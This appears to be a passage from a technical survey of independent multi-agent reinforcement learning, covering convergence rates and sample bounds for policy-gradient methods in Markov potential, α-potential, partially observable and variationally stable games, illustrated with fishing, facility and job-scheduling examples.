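| Leonardos and colleagues | ε^(−6) episodes | 1,000,000 | After every episode |
| Zhang, Ren and Li | ε^(−6) steps | 1,000,000 | Together, after long batches |
| Ding and colleagues | ε^(−5) rounds | 100,000 | Together, after batches |
| Cheng and colleagues | ε^(−5) steps | 100,000 | Together, after batches |
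| Dong and colleagues | ε^(−5) episodes | 100,000 | After every episode |
| Mao and colleagues | ε^(−4.5) episodes | about 32,000 | After every episode |
| Song, Mei and Bai | ε^(−3) episodes | 1,000 | One player at a time |

Cheng and colleagues use ε for the error per step, while the others use it for the error in the total reward, which is a stricter standard.

The bounds for independent learners guarantee that some profile in the run, or the average one, is close to equilibrium, but none covers the last iterate. With exact values, Ding and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a third method in games where two players share one reward. This method takes an extra trial step before each update and smooths its value estimates over time. Its Nash regret falls as T^(−1/6), but they give no rate for the last iterate. With the same settings, it also works in two-player zero-sum games,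 where their first method can diverge, so two players can use it without knowing whether they are partners or opponents.

### Eight players and four facilities

Leonardos and colleagues tested their method on a congestion game with eight players, four facilities (A to D) and two states. In the safe state, a player's reward is the number of players at its facility times that facility's weight, which is lowest for A and highest for D. Rewards in this state are therefore highest when everyone chooses D. But if more than four players choose the same facility, the game moves to a "distancing" state, where every reward is lower by a large constant. It returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two players.

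The players ran 20-step episodes with γ = 0.99 and averaged over 20 episodes for each update. In all ten runs, they learned to split evenly between C and D in the safe state and to spread out with two players at each facility in the distancing state. This is a desirable equilibrium, since a fifth player at D would trigger the penalty.

In experiments, the original method converged with a step size of 0.0001, about ten thousand times larger than the theorem allows (roughly 0.00000001). At 0.001 it no longer converged reliably. Ding and colleagues ran their own update on a similar game with a step size of 0.002, and it converged faster, as one would expect if dropping the visit frequency speeds up learning in the slowest states. Dong and colleagues also report faster convergence than the original method in a version of the game, over 150 updates and five runs, but they used a step size of 0.1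 for their own method and kept 0.0001 for the original.

These experiments provide little evidence about the exponents. All three papers plot the distance to the policy that the learners converged to, which shrinks in any run that converges, and none varies ε to measure how the number of samples needed grows. The players' actions also control the transitions in these experiments, so the whole game may not have a potential even though every state is a congestion game. The method may therefore have succeeded on games that the theorem does not cover.

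### How rare potentials are

The most common complaint about this work is that few games are Markov potential games. Zhang, Ren and Li concede that the condition is "rather strong and difficult to verify". An exact potential requires the gains around every closed loop of deviations to sum to zero, and a tiny random change to one player's rewards will usually break that. The fishing lake example shows how easily a seemingly ordinary game can fail this condition. Checking it is also laborious, because it requires the transition probabilities and every player's rewards, neither of which an independent learner has, and testing only deterministic policies can give the wrong answer.

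Some real problems are still Markov potential games. Games with a common reward always qualify, including those played by teams of robots or other machines with one shared objective. So do games that have a potential in every state and transitions that no player influences, such as one in which drivers choose routes while the weather changes. Zhang, Ren and Li also cite models of competing fishing fleets, a shared lake and transmitters on one radio channel, but these have continuous states and actions, so the bounds for finite state and action spaces do not apply to them directly.

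Players can run the algorithms without verifying the potential condition, since no update uses Φ. The convergence guarantee does depend on the condition, but parts of it still hold under weaker versions. If each player's gain from deviating equals the change in Φ times a constant specific to that player, Leonardos and colleagues obtain the same rates with slightly different constants. If Φ is only known to rise whenever a deviating player gains, exact gradient ascent still converges to equilibrium as long as Φ is differentiable, but they cannot give a rate because there is no bound on how quickly the gradient of Φ changes.

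Neither relaxation helps with a game that narrowly fails to have a potential, like the lake example, which was off by 0.042 around one loop. Approximate potentials handle this case by allowing an error of α in the defining equation.

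## Natural-gradient learning in exact and approximate potential games

In exact potential games, the natural policy gradient needs fewer updates than the projected gradient steps of the previous section, provided the players know their exact values. The main sample-based results for games with only an approximate potential are also based on the natural policy gradient.

### From a gradient to an exponential

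Suppose a player keeps a score θ(s, a) for every action in every state and makes each action's probability proportional to e^θ. The advantage A(s, a) is what the player gains by choosing action a once in state s and then returning to its current policy, compared with following that policy throughout. (It averages over what the other players do.) The ordinary gradient of the player's value with respect to one score is

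d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends in state s. If play spends 1% of its time in a state and the player picks a good action there 1% of the time, these two factors make the step 10,000 times smaller.

The natural gradient removes both factors. It measures the length of a step by how much the player's behavior changes, not by how much its scores change. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each score affects the actions taken. For these policies the matrix contains the same factors d(s) and π(a|s), so they cancel, and each score changes by ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ) for a step size η. Because probabilities are exponentials of scores, the new policy is

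π′(a|s) = π(a|s) × exp(ηA(s, a)/(1 − γ)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that in some state a player chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, and the step η/(1 − γ) is 1. The update multiplies the first probability by e^0.2 ≈ 1.221 and the second by e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.819, which gives 0.611 and 0.409. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40.

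The player thus learns equally fast in rare and common states, as in the update of Ding and colleagues. Unlike a projected step, a multiplicative update can never reduce a probability to zero or raise one that starts there. An action that starts with probability 10⁻⁶ and keeps a lead of 0.4 in advantage needs about 35 such updates to reach probability one half. The rule is also a form of mirror descent whose distance penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

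### Convergence with exact values

Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, proved that the players' current policies converge to a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses this update with a small enough constant step. Their proof has three parts:

1. The Fisher matrix of the joint policy splits into one block per player. Players who each follow their own natural gradient are therefore following the natural gradient of the potential.
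2. With a small enough step, the potential rises at every update until the policies stop changing.
3. The policies could in principle stop at a bad point, where some player gives zero probability to an action with a positive advantage. But if play started with every probability above zero and approached such a point, that action's probability would eventually rise at every update, so it could not tend to zero.

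This last-iterate result is a stronger kind of guarantee than the average or best-profile guarantees of the previous section, but it has no rate. It also assumes that the update's stopping points are isolated. This assumption fails if some player has a state in which its choice makes no difference to anyone, because every mixture of actions there is a stopping point.

Large steps can make this update behave chaotically, even in one-state potential games. In practice, though, the theoretical limit on step size looks far too cautious. Fox and colleagues reran the eight-player facility game of Leonardos and colleagues with a step of 0.0001, more than two million times what their theorem allows, and the policies settled in every run.

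They also tested a routing game in which four players cross a small network and earn less on crowded edges. The natural gradient converged after about 50 updates and the ordinary gradient after about 2,000. With eight players, the natural gradient still needed fewer than 100 updates, while the ordinary gradient failed to converge within 3,000 updates even with five players. Both methods used the same step size. Ordinary gradient steps are smaller in states that are visited less often, and this game can have over a thousand states, so a larger step size might have closed part of the gap.

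Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved that the average Nash gap falls to ε after on the order of 1/ε updates, where earlier proofs gave 1/ε². The earlier proofs showed that each update raises the potential by at least a constant times the square of the Nash gap. Since the potential is bounded, the squared gaps have a finite sum, and the average gap after K updates falls as 1/√K. Sun and colleagues showed that the rise is at least a constant times the gap itself, so the gaps have a finite sum and their average falls as 1/K.

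Their constant depends on what share of the gain from a full best response one update achieves. In the worked step above, switching entirely to the better action would gain 0.2, measured by the current advantages. The update gains 0.60 × 0.2 − 0.40 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04, about a fifth as much. The share depends on the probability c that the player already gives to its best action and on the suboptimality gap Δ, the lead of the best action over the next best. Here c is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4; if Δ were 0.004, the share would be 0.2%.

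Let c and Δ now stand for their smallest values over all players, states and updates. The average gap is then at most

(2Mφ / ((1 − γ)K)) × (1 + 2√n φ / (cΔ(1 − γ))),

where φ is the highest potential per step and 1/M is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. The pooled lake suits this bound well. Fishing lightly is always better there, so if both boats start by tossing a coin, c stays at or above 0.5 and Δ at or above 0.36. At γ = 0.9, the bound gives about 29,000 updates for an error of 0.5 in the discounted total. The bound for projected gradient ascent gave 1.8 billion.

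Other games can make c or Δ tiny. In the harbor game, boats that start with equal probabilities drift towards a coin toss, and the lead of the better harbor shrinks to zero on the way. Sun and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that Δ tends to a positive limit. The 1/ε rate then holds only after some finite number of updates, for which they give no bound. (The harbor game itself converges quickly anyway, since its Nash gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. The assumption is sufficient for speed but not necessary.)

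A small c is harder to handle. It means the players are stuck near a bad policy, with almost no probability on the action that would get them out. Even a single learner can need exponential time to escape under some softmax gradient methods. Adding a penalty on small probabilities prevents this, but the players then approach only the neighborhood of an equilibrium. In an experiment with three players who had 3, 4 and 5 actions and a shared random reward, Sun and colleagues saw the penalized methods start well and then stall short of equilibrium. Under the plain update, c rose towards 1 and Δ settled at a positive value.

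The plain update also did best in their version of the facility game, although they tuned its step size by grid search and took the step sizes of the projected methods from earlier papers.

Sun and colleagues' bound grows with the square root of the number of players and does not depend on the number of actions. The bound for projected gradient ascent grows in proportion to both. According to Etesami, Alatur and colleagues also showed that KL-regularized mirror descent can improve the dependence on the number of players.

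All of these players update at the same time. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (Shicong Cen, Fan Chen and Yuejie Chi, 2022) contrasts this with best-response dynamics, which reaches an equilibrium of a one-state potential game in finitely many moves but, like Nash-CA, requires players to follow a shared schedule.

### Why 1/ε updates does not mean 1/ε samples

Fox et al. and Sun et al. assume that every player learns its exact advantages after every update, and leave estimating these advantages to future work.

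A method that needs 1/ε updates can need many more samples. Suppose each update requires advantages accurate to within ε. Estimating them by averaging independent observations takes roughly 1/ε² samples per update, or 1/ε³ in total. If the player tries some action only a fraction ε of the time, learning about that action takes about 1/ε times longer, which raises the total to about 1/ε⁴. This estimate still excludes the time that play needs to return to rare states.

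Multiplicative updates make the problem worse by pushing the probability of a poor action towards zero, so players again need an exploration floor. For comparison, the sampled bounds for exact potential games in the previous section range from ε^(−4.5) to ε^(−6) when players update simultaneously.

### Potentials with an error of α

A game is an α-potential game if some function Ψ of the joint policy satisfies

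| [Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Ψ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] | ≤ α

for every player, every lone policy change and every distribution over starting states. At α = 0 this is the exact condition. At the other extreme, every game with rewards between 0 and 1 qualifies with α = 1/(1 − γ), because a constant function will do for Ψ. The label therefore says little until one knows how small α is.

The fishing lake without pooling has no exact potential. Starting from a full stock at γ = 0.9, the loop of four policy changes from the previous section changes the deviating players' discounted catch by a total of −0.37, whereas an exact potential would require zero. Any potential function must therefore be off by at least 0.092 on one of the four changes. With catches scaled to between 0 and 1, the lake's α is at least 0.023.

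A second number, the transition sensitivity δ_P, is the most that one player's action can shift the probabilities of the next state when the current state and everyone else's actions are fixed. On the lake, a boat that switches from light to heavy fishing raises the chance of depletion by 0.4, so δ_P = 0.4. When δ_P is zero, no player alone can change the probabilities of the next state.

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo et al., 2023) extends Ding et al.'s projected update to these games. In an exact potential game, the amount the potential can rise limits the total distance the policies travel. With an approximate potential, each update can add an error related to α to that limit, so the Nash regret need not vanish. The paper also analyzes sequential maximum improvement. Both methods assume exact action values.

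Their two bounds for the projected update beat the trivial bound only when α is very small. Etesami calculates that α must be below about (1 − γ)⁵/(n⁴κ²A²) and (1 − γ)⁴/(κ⁴nA), respectively, where κ is the mismatch coefficient (or, in the second limit, the number of states if that is smaller). With two players, two actions each, κ = 2 and γ = 0.9, these limits are about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. In the lake example, α is more than 10,000 times the looser limit.

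### Learning from samples in blocks

Etesami's September 2026 paper gives the first finite-time bounds for independent learners in α-potential games who see only the state, their own actions and their own costs. (Players minimize costs there, so a good action has a negative advantage.) The first of its two methods works in episodes:

1. All players keep their policies fixed until play has visited every state a set number of times.
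2. At each of these visits, a player receives one number g between −1 and 1. It credits g × (1/π(a|s) − 1) to the action it took and −g to each of the others.
3. The player averages these credits for each state and action and clips extreme values.
4. It applies the exponential update in every state. Any action that would fall below the floor, ζ divided by the number of actions, goes up to the floor, and the other probabilities shrink to make room.

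Step 4 is a KL-projected update because it selects, from the policies above the floor, the one that best balances estimated cost against KL distance from the old policy.

The theorem does not fix where g comes from. It requires only that the resulting estimates be within some bias b of the true advantages on average. The simplest choice is the player's latest cost. This ignores the action's effect on later costs, but a lone action shifts the next state by at most δ_P, so the resulting bias is at most

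L = γδ_P / (1 − γ).

L measures one player's long-run influence on the state, and it appears throughout the bounds. With high probability, the average Nash gap over T episodes is at most of order

C × T^(−1/4) + [nA(1 + L)]^(1/3) b^(2/3)/(1 − γ) + √n A^(1/3) (1 + L)^(2/3) α^(1/6)/(1 − γ) + L(1 + L)/(1 − γ).

Only the first term shrinks with more data, so the others limit how small the bound can get. The Nash gap cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the last term leaves the bound informative only if L(1 + L) is below 1. Ignoring constants, this requires δ_P below about 0.07 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.006 at γ = 0.99. On the lake, L is 3.6, so the bound is uninformative.

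The α term is nearly as strict because of its 1/6 power. For two players with two actions and negligible influence, α must be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to reduce that term to 0.1 per step.

In the rate T^(−1/4), T is the number of policy updates, not steps of play. Each update happens only after every state has been visited a number of times that can grow like √T, so T updates take on the order of T^(3/2) steps. Etesami converts the bound to steps of play and finds that the decaying term is of order N^(−1/6) after N steps.

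Convergence in exact potential games is slower than this headline result suggests. The constant C has powers of b and α in its denominator, so it grows without limit as both go to zero. An exact potential game is also an α-potential game with α = 1/T, and for unbiased estimates this gives a rate of T^(−1/6) in episodes. Etesami obtains the same rate by tuning the step size and floor differently. The same conversion as before gives N^(−1/9) in steps.

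### One sample per step

Holding policies fixed for a whole episode requires the players to agree on when episodes end. Etesami credits Maheshwari and colleagues with an earlier actor–critic method that needs no such agreement. Players observe the state and their own payoffs during one continuous run of an exact potential game. Each player updates its action values (the critic) quickly and its policy (the actor) slowly, so that the values can keep up with everyone's changing policies. The convergence guarantee is asymptotic, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

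Etesami's second method learns under the same conditions and has a convergence rate. At every step, each player draws one action, receives one number g, and uses it to estimate advantages as before. The player blends these estimates into a running average for the current state, with weight ω on the new estimates, and updates its policy only in that state. The other players' policies may change before play returns to a state and the player can update its policy there again.

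The rate comes from balancing four errors. If every factor except T is left out, three of them contribute to the squared error:

- ω, the noise that remains after averaging;
- (η/ω)², the drift of the policies while the average catches up;
- 1/(ηT), which is large if the policies have had too little time to move.

They are equal at ω = T^(−2/5) and η = T^(−3/5), where each is T^(−2/5). The floor ζ then enters twice. Rare actions magnify the squared error by 1/ζ, so the error itself becomes T^(−1/5)/√ζ, while the forced exploration adds an error of ζ. These two are equal at

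ζ = T^(−2/15),

which is the rate of the bound. Here T does count single steps.

At a rate of T^(−2/15), reaching error ε takes about ε^(−7.5) steps, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 3 × 10⁷ times as much data. The table compares the decaying terms of the two methods and leaves out constants and the fixed terms.

| Method | Decay | Needed for ε | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, counted in updates | T^(−1/4) | ε^(−4) updates | 10,000 |
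| Episodes, counted in steps | N^(−1/6) | ε^(−6) steps | 1 million |
| Episodes, exact potential and no bias, in steps | N^(−1/9) | ε^(−9) steps | 1 billion |
| One sample per step | T^(−2/15) | ε^(−7.5) steps | about 32 million |

So in an exact potential game with unbiased estimates, current proofs give the better bound to the method that updates without pausing to collect a batch.

Constants again account for most of the total step count. Suppose there are two players with two actions each, γ = 0.9, neither player influences the state, and each state always has at least a 0.1 chance of coming up next. The bound is then about 8 × 10¹⁷ steps to reach an error of 0.1 per step, ignoring logarithms and numerical factors.

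With an approximate potential, the bound stops shrinking early because it contains the factor (1/((1 − γ)T) + α)^(2/15). When α = 0.001, this factor never falls below about 0.4. Etesami avoids this amplification of α in games where Ψ is itself the discounted value of some function Φ of the state and joint action. The players estimate advantages with respect to Φ instead of their own costs. Every update then improves Ψ exactly, apart from estimation error, and α enters only once, in the final step from Ψ to the players' own gains. An α of 0.001 therefore adds only 0.001 to the bound on the gap, although the bias and influence terms remain.

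### A fixed error in place of the mismatch coefficient

None of these bounds contains the mismatch coefficient, because of the same small influence that the fixed terms require. The usual proof multiplies the measured error by the largest ratio between the deviating player's visit frequencies and those in the data. Etesami instead adds a correction for the difference between the two sets of frequencies.

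When one boat on the lake switches from light to heavy fishing, the largest ratio is 3 and the total shift in frequency is 1/3. In the variant where light fishing rarely depletes the stock, the ratio rises to about 250, but the shift is still just under 1/2. A shift can never exceed 1, and for discounted frequencies it is at most L. However, the correction does not shrink with more data, whereas enough samples can overcome a large mismatch coefficient.

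Etesami's coverage assumption is that play reaches any given state within H steps with probability at least p, as long as every action's probability stays above the floor. In the method with one sample per step, the decaying term grows with √(H/p), so doubling H/p multiplies the required data by about 13. The number of states appears only in logarithms.

This assumption can hide a dependence on accuracy. The floor falls as T grows, so if players can reach some state only through a rare action forced by the floor, p falls too, and the true rate is slower than T^(−2/15). H and p stay constant when the environment moves between states largely regardless of the players' actions.

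### Job owners who share machines

Congestion games with changing resources are the main application. Suppose three owners each send one job per step to one of two machines. Each job costs its owner 0.1 times the number of jobs on the same machine if that machine is the fast one, and 0.15 times that number if it is the slow one. Either machine can overheat, which doubles its costs until it cools.

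Suppose both machines are cool at some step, with two jobs on the fast machine and one on the slow. Robert Rosenthal's potential for congestion games adds up what each job would cost if the jobs arrived one at a time, which here gives (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.15 = 0.45. If an owner moves from the fast machine to the slow one, its cost rises by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3. The potential also rises by 0.1, to 0.1 + (0.15 + 0.3) = 0.55. The other owners' costs change by different amounts, but the potential only has to match the change in cost for the owner who moves. No owner can lower the potential by moving alone, so the original split is an equilibrium of this one step.

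Over time, an owner's choice also affects which machines overheat. Let σ be the most that one extra job can change the probabilities of a machine's next state, and let each machine's next state depend only on its own current state and load. If each player uses at most q machines at once, Etesami proves that δ_P is at most 2qσ and that the discounted Rosenthal potential works with

α = 4nqγσ / (1 − γ)².

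This estimate does not depend on the number of states, whereas Guo and colleagues' earlier estimate for congestion games could grow with it. With three owners, γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.001, α is 1.08, or about 0.11 per step. Reducing α to 0.01 per step would require σ to be about 0.0001.

For a fixed state, the owner's cost and the potential change by the same amount, so owners can learn from their own delays without knowing the potential. The resulting bound again decays as T^(−2/15), down to a floor that goes to zero with σ. Etesami gives job scheduling as an example where owners could settle into stable dispatching habits without a central scheduler. An earlier algorithm by Cui and colleagues for the same class of games also has vanishing Nash regret, but it needs a central computer to solve a large matrix game at every update.

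Etesami expects σ to be tiny in systems with many users, but that alone does not guarantee a small α, because the formula's upper bound on α depends on nσ. Suppose all owners together raise a machine's risk of overheating by 10 percentage points and contribute equally. Each owner's share shrinks as 1/n, but nσ stays at 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the upper bound is then 36, well above the trivial value of 10. The bound is informative only when the owners' combined effect on a machine is less than about 3 percentage points, though the true α may be smaller than the bound.

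### When players cannot see the state

In the work covered so far, every player sees the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, May 2026) lets each player see only a noisy signal of its own state. Each player's state depends on its own actions alone, and the players affect one another only through rewards, which have a potential at every step. Examples include transmitters sharing a channel and robots navigating together with imperfect sensors.

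A player's best action may now depend on everything it has seen. Jordan and Kamgarpour limit this dependence with an assumption called filter stability. It requires that when two different beliefs about the hidden state are updated with the same new action and signal, the distance between them shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ρ. Old information then fades, so a player can act on a window of recent signals and actions.

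If ρ = 0.5, seven further actions and signals reduce any initial disagreement to less than 1%. The window then holds eight signals and seven actions. There are 32,768 such windows with two possible signals and two actions, and about 8 × 10¹² with ten signals and five actions. In the larger case, halving the error makes the window one step longer and multiplies the number of windows by 50.

The windows serve as the states of an ordinary stochastic game. Because they cut off the history, this substitute game is only nearly a potential game, but its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original. The players don't communicate. Each estimates its own part of the substitute game from its own record and improves its policy by a softened form of policy iteration.

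The window length must grow like log(1/ε)/ρ, and the number of possible windows is exponential in that length. The samples and computation required are therefore quasi-polynomial, though not exponential in the number of players. The theorem also requires play to cover the possible windows well enough, which is a much stronger condition than covering the states. In simulations of a transmission game and a cooperative grid world, the players converged, and longer windows brought them closer to an equilibrium of the original game.

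## Games with a stable equilibrium

Without a potential, the players' gradient steps need not raise any common function. They can still lead to an equilibrium if the gradients point towards it. Let v(π) be the list of all players' gradients at the profile π, where each player differentiates its own value with respect to its own policy. An equilibrium π* is variationally stable if

v(π) · (π* − π) ≥ 0

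for every profile π. In geometric terms, the arrow v(π) never makes an angle of more than 90° with the direction to π*. If this holds only for profiles close to π*, the equilibrium is locally stable.

The fishing lake has two locally stable equilibria and one unstable one. If the boats fish heavily with probabilities p and q and maximize average reward, boat 1's gradient is (1.6q − 1.2)/D² and boat 2's is (1.6p − 1.2)/D², where D = 1.2 + 0.8p + 0.8q. When p and q are both small, both gradients are negative and move the boats towards light fishing, so light fishing by both boats is a locally stable equilibrium. Heavy fishing by both is also locally stable, because both gradients are positive near it. The third equilibrium, at p = q = 3/4, is unstable. If both probabilities drift up to 0.8, for example, both gradients become positive and push them further away. Matching pennies is on the border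 between stable and unstable. The players' joint gradient is always at 90° to the direction of equilibrium, so players who take equal small steps circle around it.

Monotonicity is a condition on every pair of profiles:

(v(π) − v(π′)) · (π′ − π) ≥ 0.

In a monotone game, every equilibrium is variationally stable over the whole policy space. If two copies of the game start at different profiles and all players follow their exact gradients in very small steps, the distance between the two profiles never grows. Strong monotonicity requires the left side of the monotonicity inequality to be at least μ times the squared distance between the profiles, for some μ > 0, so the distance shrinks.

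Suppose two fishing boats choose effort levels x and y, and earn x(3 − x − y) and y(1 − y + x) respectively. Boat 2 crowds boat 1 but benefits from following it to the fish. The gradients of the boats' earnings with respect to their own effort are 3 − 2x − y and 1 − 2y + x. This game has no exact potential, because the boats affect each other's gradients in opposite directions. But it is strongly monotone with μ = 2, and if both boats follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, each update brings them about 19% closer to the equilibrium x = y = 1.

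### Stability in finite games

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, study particular equilibria instead of particular classes of game. Their games have finitely many states and actions, general-sum rewards, and episodes that end with some minimum probability at every step. They consider three local conditions, which must hold for every profile π other than π* in some neighborhood of π*:

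| Condition | What it requires of v(π) · (π* − π) |
|---|---|
| Stable | Greater than 0 |
| Second-order stationary | At least μ‖π − π*‖² |
| Strict | At least μ‖π − π*‖ |

Second-order stationarity means that the pull towards equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance. It is like the second-derivative test for a maximum, with the matrix of derivatives of v replacing the second derivatives. At a strict equilibrium, every player has a deterministic policy and any other policy is worse to first order, so the pull does not fade as the players get close. For example, each boat's gradient is still −0.83 when both boats fish lightly.

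Giannou and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a second-order stationary equilibrium that is not strict. In their setting, where play can reach every state, there are none. A player that mixes two actions in some state at equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so if it alone changes the mixture, its value stays the same and its gradient does not move it back toward the equilibrium. The product in the table is then zero, which violates even the weakest condition. The same happens if an unused action is as good as the one in use. A stable equilibrium of such a game is therefore always strict, and the theorems below do not cover mixed equilibria.

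### Convergence from nearby

The players use the same update as in the sampled method of Leonardos and colleagues, with projected REINFORCE steps and a small share of random play, but here the step size and the share of random play shrink over time. After n episodes, the step size is c/(n + m), for constants c and m, and the share of random play is proportional to 1/√(n + m).

If play starts close enough to a second-order stationary equilibrium and m is large enough, the players' policies converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. In runs that stay near the equilibrium, the expected squared distance to it falls as 1/√n.

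The proof follows the squared distance from π* and asks what one update does to it. With exploration share x, and leaving out constants, three effects matter after n episodes:

- The pull towards equilibrium removes a share 2μc/n of the squared distance.
- Exploration bias adds about x/n, because the players estimate the gradient at the profile they played, random actions included.
- Noise adds about 1/(n²x), because rare actions make REINFORCE noisy.

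Gains and losses balance when the squared distance is about x + 1/(nx). This is smallest at x = 1/√n, which gives the rate.

The distance itself falls as n^(−1/4). Since the Nash gap is at most a constant times the distance, reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of ε^(−4) episodes, compared with ε^(−6) for Leonardos and colleagues in potential games. The faster rate also applies to the current policies rather than the best profile in the run, but only if the players are already near the equilibrium.

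Better feedback gives faster convergence. When gradient estimates are unbiased and have bounded noise, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls as 1/n, and no method can improve on that rate. With exact gradients and a small constant step size, the distance shrinks exponentially.

The 1/√n rate also requires c to be larger than 1/(4μ), but the players do not know μ. If c is below this threshold, the squared distance falls only as n^(−2μc). At μc = 0.05, reducing the squared distance tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as many episodes.

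### How near the players must start

A streak of bad luck can push players out of the neighborhood of an equilibrium, possibly permanently. Giannou and colleagues prevent this, with high probability, by keeping the total error over the run small. The total bias stays finite if the product of the step size and the exploration share shrinks faster than 1/n. The total noise stays finite if the squared step size divided by the exploration share also shrinks faster than 1/n. For step sizes that fall as n^(−p), both conditions can hold only if p is above 2/3.

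The players must start well inside the region where the gradient points inward. Let that region be a ball of radius R around the equilibrium π*, and let a be the error that the proof tolerates. The players start within √(2a) of π*, and half their squared distance from it can grow to at most 2a + √a. This bound must not exceed R²/2, so that they stay inside the ball. (The paper has R instead of R²/2, apparently by mistake.) The players must therefore start within about 0.15 of π* if R = 0.5, and 0.007 if R = 0.1.

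A smaller region also requires smaller early steps. In the proof, m grows as the inverse square of the product of a and the allowed failure probability. Halving that probability therefore quadruples m, and reducing R from 0.5 to 0.1 makes m about 190,000 times as large. The policies change little in the first m episodes because the steps are so small.

### Reaching the equilibrium exactly

A small change to the update, called lazy projection, lets the policies reach a strict equilibrium π* exactly after finitely many episodes. With the ordinary update, a player may reach the right deterministic policy and then leave it after one misleading gradient estimate. A player using lazy projection instead keeps an unprojected running total of its gradient steps and projects it only to obtain its next policy.

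When a player has two actions, the projection gives a deterministic policy once one action's total leads the other's by at least 1. If the lead has grown to 5, a bad estimate that reduces it by 0.3 does not change the policy. Near a strict equilibrium, the equilibrium action's lead grows on average at every update while the accumulated errors stay bounded, so the policy stops changing after some episode.

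The players must again start near the equilibrium, here meaning that their initial totals already favor the equilibrium actions. Giannou and colleagues show that the players then converge with high probability if the steps are small enough. They know of only one comparable earlier result, by Zhang, Ren and Li, which requires exact gradients.

A finite number of episodes can still be very large. If the right action's lead grows by only 0.01 per unit of step size, the step sizes must add up to about 100 before the lead grows by 1. That takes about 90,000 episodes with steps of n^(−0.7), about 2 × 10¹⁰ with steps of n^(−0.9), and about 10⁴³ with steps of 1/n.

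The players also keep exploring by mixing random actions into their policies. The underlying policies become exact, but actual play approaches equilibrium only as fast as the share of random actions falls. With step sizes of n^(−0.7), that share must fall more slowly than n^(−0.4). The players could stop exploring once their underlying policies are exact, but they cannot tell when that happens.

### Finding the neighborhood

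None of these rates includes the time learners take to get near an equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues note that a game can have several equilibria, and that gradient learners can also settle into cycles that contain no equilibrium. In such games, the convergence guarantee has to be local.

On the lake, boats that take small exact gradient steps end up fishing lightly whenever p + q starts below 1.5, which covers 7/8 of all starting points. Nearly all the others lead to heavy fishing. In larger games, there is no guarantee that play will get close to a stable equilibrium. For example, five players with two actions in each of four states have 20 probabilities to set. If the safe neighborhood requires each to be within 0.1 of its equilibrium value, a random start falls inside it with probability 10⁻²⁰. Play that starts outside may drift in, but the theorem does not establish whether it will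 or how long it would take.

As a practical compromise, Giannou and colleagues suggest using a constant step size for much of the training, as Leonardos and colleagues do, and then shrinking it as 1/n. The constant-step phase has its own guarantee in potential games, but in other games nothing ensures that it ends near a stable equilibrium.

The learning rule can affect which equilibrium the players reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players react to the previous round. For some discount factors and exploration rates, the game has one equilibrium where both players always defect and another where both cooperate as long as the previous round was cooperative. Players who switch at once to each newly learned best response reach the cooperative equilibrium from 1/4 of starting points. If they adjust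 gradually, the share guaranteed to reach it can rise to 3/8 when the payoffs are favorable, and in one set of simulations the share that reached it rose by almost 150%. With other payoffs, gradual adjustment favors defection.

Martucci and colleagues also prove convergence with high probability in weakly acyclic games, where players can get from any deterministic profile to an equilibrium by best-responding one at a time. The theorem gives no convergence rate and requires sufficiently long batches of play between updates. The players reach an equilibrium among policies with a fixed amount of exploration.

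### Convergence from any starting point

Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, drop the requirement to start nearby. Instead, they assume that some equilibrium is variationally stable over the whole policy space. (In their terms, a Minty variational inequality has a solution.)

This rules out every game with two strict equilibria. At a strict equilibrium, the gradient points against every change of policies, including a move towards the other equilibrium, so the other equilibrium cannot be variationally stable. The lake, Chicken and the harbor game fail the condition. So does the one-state zero-sum example that Daskalakis and colleagues found, although the extragradient method converged on it in their experiment.

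Variational stability alone does not stop players from circling, as matching pennies shows. Chen and Li therefore have the players solve a series of easier games:

1. Each player adds a penalty for moving away from its current policy parameters. If the penalty is strong enough, the modified game is strongly monotone and has a single solution.
2. In round k, the players take k extragradient steps towards that solution.
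3. They take the result as their new parameters and start the next round.

The guarantee is for a weighted average of Nash regret, in which later profiles count more. With exact gradients, the profile of round k has weight √k, so the 10,000th profile counts ten times as much as the 100th. This average tends to zero, a property the paper calls weighted asymptotic Nash equilibrium. If all players stop at the same random round, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, each player's expected gain from deviating also tends to zero.

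With exact gradients, the bound falls as K^(−1/4) after K rounds, so reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^(−4) rounds. Because later rounds are longer, this requires about ε^(−8) updates in total. That count is too pessimistic because the proof replaces an error that shrinks exponentially within each round with a much larger one of order 1/√k. Keeping the exponential term improves the rate to K^(−1/2), or about ε^(−2) rounds and ε^(−4) updates, without changing the algorithm.

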